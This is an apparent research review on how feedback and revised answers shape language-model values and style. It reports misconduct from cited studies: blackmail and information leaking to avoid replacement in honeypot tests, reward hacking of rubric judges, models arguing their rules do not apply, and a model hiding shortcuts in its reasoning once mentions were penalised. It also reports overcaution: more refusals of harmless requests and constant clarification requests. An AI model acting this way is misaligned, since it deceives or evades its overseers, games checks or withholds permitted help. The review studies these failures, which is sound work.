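| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None of these datasets | 22% |
| Honeypots, assistant declines (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of data, written with the best instruction | about 3% |
| A larger version of that dataset (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
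| Difficult advice without the prompt rewrite (step 4) | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the answer rewrite (step 6) | 19% |

The difficult advice dataset therefore matched the larger honeypot dataset with about 1/28 as much text. Rewriting the answers accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Rewriting the prompts may not have mattered, because the difference between 1% and 2% was within the margin of error.

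### What the rewrite might have added

Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that revising acceptable answers can change a model's conduct elsewhere. Training on the first drafts lowered misconduct by three percentage points, while training on the rewrites lowered it by about 21. They describe the conduct in the first drafts as correct too, but don't report a separate pass rate for them. The drafts were also written with the help of an instruction based on the constitution.

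But the model trained only on the rewritten answers, without the critiques or the original drafts. The experiment therefore supports using comments to produce better answers for a model to imitate, as Scheurer and colleagues did with summaries. It doesn't test methods that train on the comments themselves. Whether the critique helps with revision is also uncertain, because the large models in the original work on constitutional AI revised about as well without one.

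The rewrite could also have changed several things at once. A new version of the advice on the January sale might give the stronger reason, ask when the customer signed the contract, suggest a better next step and be twice as long. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but they didn't test a rewrite that improved only the reasons. In one of their side results, misconduct fell further when they put an instruction to be ruthless in front of highly aligned answers during training, which shows that the answers aren't all that matters.

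*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of values from the effect of good writing. Lowet and Kurzeja used nearly the same pipeline, including the final rewrite, to make two collections of stories and advice of about 45 million tokens each. They based one on Claude's constitution and the other on an invented handbook of careful work in subjects such as cooking and gardening, with no ethical content. They then trained a LoRA, a small add-on to a model's weights, on each collection and attached it to Qwen3.5-4B.

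Without an add-on, the model leaked embarrassing information in 39% of tests where leaking would help it reach its goal or avoid replacement. The add-on trained on the constitution cut this by 36 to 39 percentage points in three training runs. The add-on trained on the handbook made no reliable difference, so well-written, carefully revised text was not enough by itself.

A model that has become worse at using tools will also leak less, because leaking requires sending an email. Worse tool use can't explain the whole difference between the constitution and handbook add-ons, though. One of each lowered scores on a tool-use test by 12 or 13 points, but the constitution add-on cut leaking by 36 points and the handbook add-on didn't cut it at all. The problem was more serious with a second type of add-on, which changes the model's internal activations. Its handbook version cut leaking by 19 to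 28 points but also lowered the tool-use score by 33.

The LoRA trained on the constitution made the model refuse more harmless requests, and the model's self-preservation score rose from 2.0 to about 3.2 on a ten-point scale where higher is worse. But in the same tests, its score for encouraging users' delusions fell from 8.6 to between 4 and 5. The comparison can't separate the effects of ethical reasons from those of ethical conduct, because the collection based on the constitution contained both.

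### Conduct outside the honeypots

A model could learn to behave well only in honeypots, so Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated assessment that covers many kinds of misconduct. Training on honeypots didn't reduce misconduct on the parts of the assessment that were unlike the training data. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score, even though its training dataset was the smallest.

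Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them, in situations far from its training data. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differed in many other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a finite set of failures, so a failure rate of 0% doesn't show that a model is safe. They also note that most of the experiments used mid-sized and small Claude models, and that other developers' models may respond differently. They can't fully explain why the methods work, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

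### The same answers, two different values

Reasons might generalise better than demonstrations because a demonstration usually fits several principles, and those principles can require different conduct in a new case. For example, advice against the December entry could come from respect for the law, concern for people who rely on the accounts, or fear of being caught. Ten thousand more answers with the same verdict could leave all three explanations possible.

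Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this idea on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained each copy on artificial documents about a model's intended values. One copy's documents attributed a set of cheese preferences to valuing affordability, while the other's attributed the same preferences to support for America. Both copies then had identical fine-tuning on statements such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie.

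Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The documents had a weaker effect alone than with the fine-tuning.

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of this. If A and B are two possible motives and D is the training data, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

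The cheese preferences are about equally likely under both motives, so the last fraction is close to 1. The odds therefore stay roughly the same as they were after the documents, however many examples there are. Training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the formula shows why an explanation can matter most when the demonstrations are ambiguous.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on honeypots, using a longer specification about self-preservation. It explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They fine-tuned on single exchanges in which the assistant behaved well.

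| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning on good answers | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining's advantage shrank with more fine-tuning data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on up to 80,000 answers with reasoning, misconduct fell almost to zero with or without midtraining. Enough well-reasoned answers could therefore reduce misconduct on this test as much as midtraining does, but this would require more fine-tuning data.

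They then compared three specifications that shared the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third added more detailed sub-rules and was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. Explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm, which Qwen2.5-32B did in 20% of cases with rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. So explanations helped, but part of the benefit came from more detailed guidance of any kind.

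Documents also had to link a value to the conduct explicitly, not just mention both, according to The Decoder's news article about the study, *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. If the same is true of revised answers, "honesty matters, and I'd advise against the December entry" would teach less than "I'd advise against the December entry because people who rely on the accounts would be misled".

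### A few contrary examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how firmly a model holds a value it has learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter loosely based on fairness or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest.

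When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew against the charter, and repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time.

Bayes' rule makes such a reversal less surprising. If each contrary example were just 10% more likely under the profit motive, 164 of them would multiply the odds in its favour by about six million. Ambiguous examples would not offset this, however many there were, because they are equally likely under either motive.

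Baines and colleagues found a weaker effect in the other direction. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the ambiguous examples, but 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter instead.

The conduct in the contrary examples went against the value in the documents, so these results don't show what happens when the conduct is right but some of the reasons are poor. They do mean that a developer who revises thousands of acceptable answers should worry about a few revisions that reverse sound advice. A reviewer who accepts moving the sale because "everyone does it" may do damage far out of proportion to their share of the data.

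Values also carried over unevenly to rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Explaining these rules helped, but it was a poor substitute for examples. The fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time after reading about the charter and 19% without doing so. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

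### Did the model learn to recognise tests?

A lower misconduct rate could mean that the model is better at detecting tests. Blackmail scenarios look staged, and training on ethical dilemmas might make a model more likely to treat any dilemma as a test.

Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this objection. Anthropic pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 before publishing the blackmail research, so the model couldn't have learned about those scenarios in pretraining. If recognising honeypots were enough, the 10,000 examples that most resembled the tests should have worked well, but they left misconduct at 15%. The difficult advice examples contained no honeypots and worked much better. In a published sample of its reasoning, the trained model compares five options, rejects blackmail as manipulation for its own preservation, and never suggests that the scenario is artificial.

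However, a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing, and the wider assessment also consists of tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't report how often their trained models suspected they were being tested. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* lists awareness of being tested among the possible effects of training on documents about AI conduct, and recommends measuring it. Until someone measures this in models trained on difficult advice, the objection remains open.

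### Results from other laboratories

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* is the closest replication by another developer. The team described some positive traits, generated "difficult advice" prompts, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro draft answers and refine them in a separate conversation. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on the result. The tests differed from the training data in several ways:

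- A person with delusions, played by another model, tries to get the assistant to confirm them.
- An agent can meet its target by breaking a constraint.
- An agent with access to email learns of a threat to its autonomy.
- An auditor applies increasing pressure over five turns to make the model violate a particular trait.

Fine-tuning on the advice improved conduct on all four, with gains that Google DeepMind calls mild to significant. The team recommends saving the most expensive models for critique and rewriting because that stage seemed the most important. They based this on experience and didn't train a model on the unrefined drafts for comparison. The drop in misconduct from 19% without the rewrite to about 1% with it has therefore still been shown in only one model at one laboratory.

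The team also found that a model can learn the wrong lesson from good answers. They wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a question left out something important, and every example in the dataset showed a sensible request for clarification. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The same could happen with the comment about the contract date. If a developer revises hundreds of answers to ask for a missing fact and includes none where the user has already given enough information, the model may learn to ask every time.

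OpenAI reported a negative result in March 2026. Its researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, mostly accounts of AI systems making a choice and the reasons for it. One model was trained on accounts of good choices and another on accounts of bad ones. Both then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but no safety training. They behaved about equally well in realistic conversations. On tests of agents, neither differed on average from a model trained without such documents.

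The documents described fictional systems in a narrow set of situations, and no fine-tuning on good answers followed. The experiment is therefore a poor test of difficult advice, but it shows that text containing reasons won't reliably improve conduct by itself. Kutasov and colleagues had more success when they trained small Claude models on documents about the constitution. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless conduct and so encouraged the same behavior.

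### Reasons a model gives and reasons it acts on

In *Teaching Claude Why*, "reasoning" means the explanation in the visible answer. The training examples had no private reasoning stage. A model could learn to write such explanations while something else determined its behavior, much as people can give a respectable reason for a choice they made for a different one.

The cheese experiment is evidence that teaching a model reasons can affect its choices in new situations. Both copies of the model learned from the same statements about cheese, so their different choices about art and politics must have come from the different explanations. The honeypot results also support this, since training on explanations changed the model's actions as well as what it wrote.

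In other experiments, what models said did not match what they did. After the 164 contrary examples, the model in the shipping experiment mostly chose the cheapest crew, but it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented exploiting flaws in a scoring system as acceptable, hoping that models that learned to cheat this way would not then behave badly in general. The models described such cheating favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat through reinforcement learning.

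The most direct challenge comes from *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026). The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reasons. The second told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favour America. When the researchers asked the models to explain their preferences, the second model's answers cited its constitution and the third's cited benefits to America, so both had learned to give the reasons they were taught. But the three models differed little on tests of honesty, misconduct and ability.

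Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the three models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. All three learned to do this about equally readily, and by the end they did it nearly as often as a model that had learned no constitution. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The model without a constitution argued this way in only 34% of its harmful answers, so a model can evidently learn enough about a rule to argue around it.

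These results conflict with what Li and colleagues found about explanations, which may be partly because the reasons differed in quality. In the third constitution, the reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That does little to help a model decide whether a particular request is harmful. The explanations in the earlier study dealt with the temptations the model would face. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

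For the January sale, this favours a reason that changes what the model would do. "Good advice protects the company's reputation" is an explanation, but it does not rule out a false entry that nobody will discover. A reason based on the people who would be misled rules out that entry as well. A model trained on revisions that give the second reason is more likely to refuse to make the entry itself when it has access to the accounts, a situation that its training on advice did not include.

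## When does feedback change only the style?

Training on revised answers can also change how a model's answers read without changing its conduct. Stylistic drift is a gradual change in wording, length, tone or format with no matching gain in substance. It becomes more likely as answers improve, even if the judges' standards stay the same.

### A fixed taste among converging answers

An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a judge scores every answer as

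$$s = q + 0.3f$$

where q is the answer's quality and f is some feature of its style, such as warmth or length. The two vary independently, and f has a variance of 1. Multiplying f by 0.3 multiplies its variance by 0.09, so the share of the differences in score that comes from style is

$$\frac{0.09}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + 0.09}$$

If quality also has a variance of 1, as it might early in training, style explains 8% of the differences in score. Once nearly all the answers are good and the variance of quality has fallen to 0.04, style explains 69%. The last two columns of the table show which of two random answers gets the higher score, assuming that q and f both follow bell curves.

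| Variance of quality | Differences in score due to style | Better answer scores higher | Answer with more of the style feature scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 91% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 83% | 67% |
| 0.09 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.04 | 69% | 69% | 81% |

The judge's preference for f is equally strong in every row. At first it rarely matters, because an answer that recommends the false December entry might be two units worse than one that advises against it, and a warm opening can't make up for that. But when both answers advise against the entry, they might differ in quality by only 0.1, while an ordinary difference in warmth is worth 0.3.

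When training uses these scores, a small idealised step changes the average of any feature in proportion to its covariance with the advantage. With GRPO, that covariance rises from 0.29 in the first row to 0.83 in the last for style, and falls from 0.96 to 0.11 for quality. Style therefore changes almost three times as fast in the last row as in the first, and quality less than an eighth as fast. Without GRPO's division by σ, the covariance for style stays at 0.3, but for quality it still falls from 1 to 0.04.

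Written comments can shift toward style in the same way, even without scores. Suppose a reviewer writes one comment on each answer that bothers them, and dislikes the opening of 300 answers in every thousand. If another 500 answers have a real flaw, 38% of the comments will be about openings. If only another 20 do, the share rises to 94%. Style can therefore dominate the training data even if the reviewer doesn't invent faults, as some models do when asked to criticise sound work.

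The illustration holds the variance of f at 1, so it omits the possibility that the model's answers also become alike in style. If they did, the judge's taste would affect the scores less. If only style is left to improve, a score that mostly reflects style may be measuring the right thing, though whether it does harm depends on which styles the judge prefers.

### Rubrics that reward adding things

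Many rubrics inherently reward longer answers. Researchers at Scale AI measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and used one judge model to mark the answers during training. Three stronger models from different companies then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it.

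On the medical questions, with the better of two training judges, the three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated separate qualities on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
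| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

To look for an explanation in the rubrics, the researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalise unwanted content or require the judge to check that a claim is true. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Its answers also became much longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

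Someone writing a rubric can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer might mislead or ramble. Adding another relevant-looking sentence therefore has a good chance of earning credit and little chance of losing any.

The researchers call this evidence correlational, and they ran each training set-up only once. The three comparison models also have their own biases and may favor shorter answers, although that wouldn't explain why they found more factual errors. Training still rewarded padding even though the original model met barely a quarter of the criteria for inclusion and so had plenty of useful content to add.

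Overall quality fell more when the training judge was weaker. At each check, the researchers measured the share of criteria the judge had begun to credit since the previous check that all three stronger models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Using GPT-OSS-120B roughly halved the loss in overall quality, and the rest of the loss came from the rubric's criteria.

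One of their diagnostics helps tell learning from drift without an outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking or grew again partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. This problem was not visible in the training judge's own scores, which were highest at or near the end.

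### Credit for empty statements

A judge can give credit for a sentence that lacks what the criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this vacuous credit. In its example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

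Fan and Yoon tested how common this is by deleting text from 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a particular criterion. They had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each answer. In one copy it removed everything that met the criterion but kept the generic statements, and in the other it removed generic statements but kept the required content.

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without generic statements |
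|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the content that a criterion asked for therefore made an answer lose credit less than a third of the time. Some edits may have left a trace of that content, but that's unlikely to explain why so many answers kept their credit. Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B with each of these judges. The training score rose in both cases, while the scores from three stronger judges fell.

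Such sentences fit easily into ethical advice. Suppose the rubric for the January sale includes the criterion "identifies who would be harmed", and eight answers all meet the other three criteria. One names the people who rely on the accounts. A second says "it's important to consider everyone this could affect". The other six mention nobody. If the judge correctly credits only the first answer, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If the judge also credits the second, both get +1.73. Training then encourages the empty sentence as strongly as the real reason, and the empty sentence is easier to reuse because it fits almost any prompt.

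In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives each criterion three marks: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest mark counts. Their full method beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, and by 2 to 3 points on the hard part of HealthBench. The full method also rewrites criteria during training, adds altered versions of the prompts, and rewards answers from which a small model can recover the key facts, so these gains don't measure the effect of the three marks alone.

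### More persuasive answers

Controlling length may not prevent drift, because scores can rise while answers get shorter. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on its preferences. The required answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds, the model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were right stayed at about 20%.

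The wrong answers that the judge accepted had become shorter on average, with a clean structure and bad arithmetic. Models that had played no part in the training also accepted them. Even when judges from three model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers after one round, up from 44%. When Zhou rewarded correct results instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's approval stayed in line with accuracy. So the problem came from using the judge's score as the reward, not from the training method.

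This is more than a change of style in the usual sense, because the errors themselves changed. But it shares the main feature of drift, which is that answers look better to the judge without being better.

Zhou also derived a limit on the problem. Let a be the share of answers that are right, p the share that the judge accepts, u the share of wrong answers it accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects. Then

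$$p - a = (1-a)\,u - a\,m \le 1 - a$$

The judge can't overstate the model's accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason step by step and got 84% of problems right, the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 points. The judge didn't overstate accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the model got 89% of answers right.

That's reassuring only for the criterion that answers already pass. Suppose 99% of answers about the January sale advise against the December entry, but only 30% give a reason that would still hold if the entry were legal. A judge checking the advice can be fooled by at most 1% of answers, while a judge checking the reason can be fooled by up to 70%. Comments on acceptable answers mostly concern things like the reason.

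Making the judge commit to its own result first helped most. A judge that was only told to work out the problem again accepted 72% of wrong answers, while one that had to settle on its own result before using the given answer accepted 1.2%. A judge of advice could likewise write down the strongest reason it can think of before reading any answers. A program can compare numbers but not advice, so the judge would still have to decide whether two differently worded reasons mean the same thing.

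### Revising the same text again and again

An early experiment in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split without changing any weights. It started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model scored each essay and wrote comments, another copy revised it, and they repeated this five times. The rubric covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vividness of detail and the writer's voice. Three people with a background in the humanities then rated each version on the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay.

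GPT-3.5's scores for its own revisions rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. People saw grammar and punctuation improve throughout. Their ratings for the other three qualities levelled off after one revision or later got worse.

The model's scores clearly diverged from the human ratings when the judge and author copies had read the same earlier rounds. When one had read more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A third copy that read each essay by itself gave scores close to the human ones, so the gap wasn't simply due to generous scoring. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge and an author with a shared history come to misread the rubric in the same way.

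GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human ratings of its later essays were rising. Both models are now very old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. The GPT-3.5 pattern is still a useful warning about repeatedly criticizing good work, because the first round brought most of the improvement that readers noticed and later rounds mostly raised the judge's scores.

### A penalty on written reasoning

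In all these cases, the answer itself changed. Google has described training that accidentally changed what a model wrote about its conduct, while the conduct got slightly worse.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misconduct, such as taking a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and wasn't part of any released model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2%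 to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 46 of those were silent, up from 11, and about 80 were mentioned, down from 89. On that assumption, much of the 61% fall came from the model using fewer words about each shortcut.

Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut changes what the model says rather than what it does. Suppose a shortcut always passes the tests and earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and mentioning a shortcut loses 0.5 points. An honest attempt then earns 0.6 on average, which is more than the 0.5 for a shortcut the model mentions but less than the 1 for a shortcut it doesn't mention. Training will favour the unmentioned shortcut as soon as the model produces it often enough to be rewarded.

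Google's report compares this run with a similar one in which the scorer could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The effect may also depend on the model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures and notes that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with less control might be less able to take a shortcut without mentioning it.

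Ordinary feedback on answers differs from this because users read the answer, so better wording can help them. Written reasoning is useful to a developer mainly as evidence of what the model is doing, and training it to look better destroys that evidence without helping anyone. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Comments on answers can still have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose an answer advises against the December entry because an auditor might notice, and the reviewer writes "Don't mention auditors". The model can comply by dropping the sentence while still basing its advice on the chance of discovery. Its next answer would look better, but the reviewer would have lost the only visible sign of the poor reason behind it.

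### When a change of style is an improvement

None of this makes style unimportant. The grammar in Pan and colleagues' essays got better by the readers' own ratings. The trained medical model lost almost three points out of seven for conciseness, so a reviewer who had told it to cut the padding would have been giving good advice about style. Fan and Yoon reward style on purpose. They multiply the rubric score by

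$$\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

where Q is the lowest of an answer's marks for relevance, coherence and concision, each from 0 to 1. A padded answer can lose up to half its score, which protects its substance from the incentive to add things.

In the illustration at the start, a taste for f is an error only if f does nothing for the reader. If each unit of warmth really were worth 0.3 to users, it would be part of quality and the score would be right to include it. More often, a stylistic feature helps up to a point. Suppose its true value is

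$$v(f) = 0.3f - 0.1f^2$$

Adding warmth improves an answer at first, but the best amount is 1.5 units, and anything beyond 3 is worse than none. A judge that adds 0.3 to the score for each unit will keep raising the score past 1.5, so the scores won't show where the answers start getting worse.

The same edit can improve one answer and change only the style of another. For example, moving the advice against the December entry to the first sentence helps a user who has to reply to the manager within minutes. Readers who haven't seen the comment should also find the advice faster, and the answer shouldn't lose a correct fact or reason.

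Whether a change of style is useful also depends on the prompt. A warm opening suits someone who is panicking about a presentation, but adds little for someone who wants to know which month a sale belongs in. A model that learns to open warmly for the first person and answer the second directly has learned something about readers, whereas one that starts every answer with the same two sympathetic sentences has learned what the reviewer likes.

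Style and values are hardest to separate when tone is part of treating someone well. The user with the January sale might be afraid of losing their job if they refuse. Acknowledging this fear changes only the wording, but it can make the user more willing to follow the advice. Taking the fear into account may also lead the model to suggest a safer way to raise the matter with the manager. The feedback "Open more warmly" applies equally to this user and to one who is merely curious about accounting rules, so a model could satisfy it with the same sentence for both.

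## What should a reviewer write, and how can its effect be checked?

A useful comment takes longer to write than "Open more warmly", so a reviewer has to choose which acceptable answers to comment on. Researchers have used models to test some of the relevant advice, usually with another model as the reviewer. The rest is based on studies of people or inferred from how the training methods work.

### Which answers to comment on

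The best candidates for written feedback are answers that passed by luck or for a poor reason, because rewarding them again strengthens whatever produced them. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found many such answers from a small Qwen model they had trained only on whether its results were right. The model would test a rule for n = 1 and conclude that it held for every n, or work through several confused steps and then suddenly write the correct result. When it had to answer without any working, its 64 most likely guesses included the right result in 83% of the cases where the result had appeared suddenly, so it had probably memorised some of these results.

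Mang and colleagues then trained with a reward model that graded the whole solution against a rubric for that problem. The sudden jumps became 71% less common. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Judging how a model reached a right answer can therefore change how it reasons. However, this experiment used scores instead of comments, and a derivation is easier to check than a reason given for advice.

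When the answer is advice, a reviewer can start by imagining that the stated reason no longer applied. The false entry would mislead people just as much if December were a quiet month for the accounts department, so the workload was not a good reason to refuse it. In a related check from *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a second model predicts the answer from the question and the written reasoning. This check would be less useful for the sales record, because most models could guess the advice from the question alone.

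Reviewers should also read several answers to the same prompt. A comment on the reason behind an answer is probably more useful when the answers give different reasons, judging by students, who gained most from feedback on right answers when they had doubted them.

If people who haven't read the comment wouldn't prefer the revised answer, the reviewer should write nothing. A slight preference may not even last in the person who holds it. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. (They could also answer "about the same", so these figures aren't comparable with a coin toss.)

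A developer can't run a blind comparison for every comment, but can run one for a kind of comment that reviewers write often, such as advice about openings. A reasonable bar is for at least eight out of ten readers to choose the revision, which would happen only about 5% of the time if readers had no real preference. To test a revision that gives a better reason, the comparison should include a follow-up message for which the two reasons lead to different advice. For example, readers may like both versions equally until the user replies that the company's lawyer has approved the entry.

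### What to put in the comment

A full comment has four parts, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Part | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The feature that made the answer right | Keeps it in the revision, and separates it from tone and length | Tested on models: training on praised and faulted phrases beat one score per answer |
| The reason it matters | Helps the model apply it elsewhere | Tested on models, but with rewritten answers and training documents, not with comments |
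| A condition under which the advice would change | Discourages the model from applying the reason everywhere | Inferred from people who over-applied patterns, and from a Gemini model that learned to ask for clarification every time |
| A nearby case that the same reason decides | Separates this reason from others that support the same verdict | Inferred from experiments in which identical answers fitted two different values |

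### A full comment on the January sale

By this standard, the developer should leave "Great answer" out of the training data and can just record that the answer passed. "Open more warmly" could become useful if the reviewer adds a condition, such as "if the user seems afraid of losing their job", and if readers who don't know which version is which prefer the revised answer.

The other two comments are worth developing. One reviewer wrote that misleading people is the stronger reason and gave a nearby case in which the entry is legal, but didn't say what to keep or when moving a sale would be right. The other asked about the contract date, which supplied a condition, but made no exception for users who have already given the date. The date of signature may also not determine when the sale counts, since under common accounting rules a sale usually counts when the customer receives the goods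 or service. Reviewers should check such points before their comments affect thousands of examples.

Combining the two gives this comment:

> Keep the advice against the December entry and the suggestion to talk to the manager. Change the main reason to say that people who rely on the accounts, such as lenders, would think the company had sold more by the end of December than it had, even if the entry is legal. The advice would change if the sale really belongs in December, so ask when the customer signed and received the goods, unless the user has already said. The same reason rules out moving a December cost into January to improve the year's figures, but not correcting a sale that someone entered in the wrong month.

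A model or a person could then revise the answer as follows:

> I wouldn't record this in December if the sale happened in January. Anyone who relies on the accounts, such as a lender, would think the company had sold more by the end of the year than it had. It may also be illegal, but I'd advise against it even if it were legal. When did the customer sign, and when did they receive the goods? If both were in December, the sale may belong in December, and your accounts team can confirm that. If not, you could tell your manager that you can't date the sale in December but can list it separately as a deal that closed in early January.

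The revision doesn't mention the December cost or the correction, so a model that only imitates revised answers would learn nothing from those parts of the comment. A developer can turn those parts into two new prompts, one where the model should object and one where it should help. The revision is also longer than the original, so any later improvement could be partly due to length.

### Rewarding critics for better revisions

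Reviewers rarely find out whether their comments helped. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes refinement-oriented critique optimisation, a method that trains model critics using a measure of whether their critiques led to better answers. For each answer, the critic writes four critiques, and the model that wrote the answer produces five revisions from each. A judge compares every revision with the original answer in both orders. A critique's utility U is the average result over these ten comparisons, counting a win for the revision as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

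Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(c_i)}{p(c_i)} + \log Z - \frac{U(c_i)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

Here p is the untrained critic's probability of writing critique c, p with the subscript θ is the trained critic's, N is the number of critiques, β controls how far the critic may change, and Z is the average of e to the power U/β. The loss is zero when training has multiplied each critique's probability by that exponential and divided it by Z. Suppose a critic could write only four comments on the January sale, each equally likely at first. With β at 0.2 and invented utilities, the result would be:

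| Comment | Utility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask when the customer signed | 0.9 | 25% | 72% |
| Open more warmly | 0.6 | 25% | 16% |
| Great answer | 0.5 | 25% | 10% |
| A mistaken objection to the reason | 0.2 | 25% | 2% |

The comment "Great answer" scores 0.5 if the model responds by copying its answer, so a comment that changes nothing scores higher than one that makes the answer worse. This scoring suits answers that are already acceptable. The critic also picks up the judge's preferences, so a request for warmth can score higher than either comment if the judge likes warm answers.

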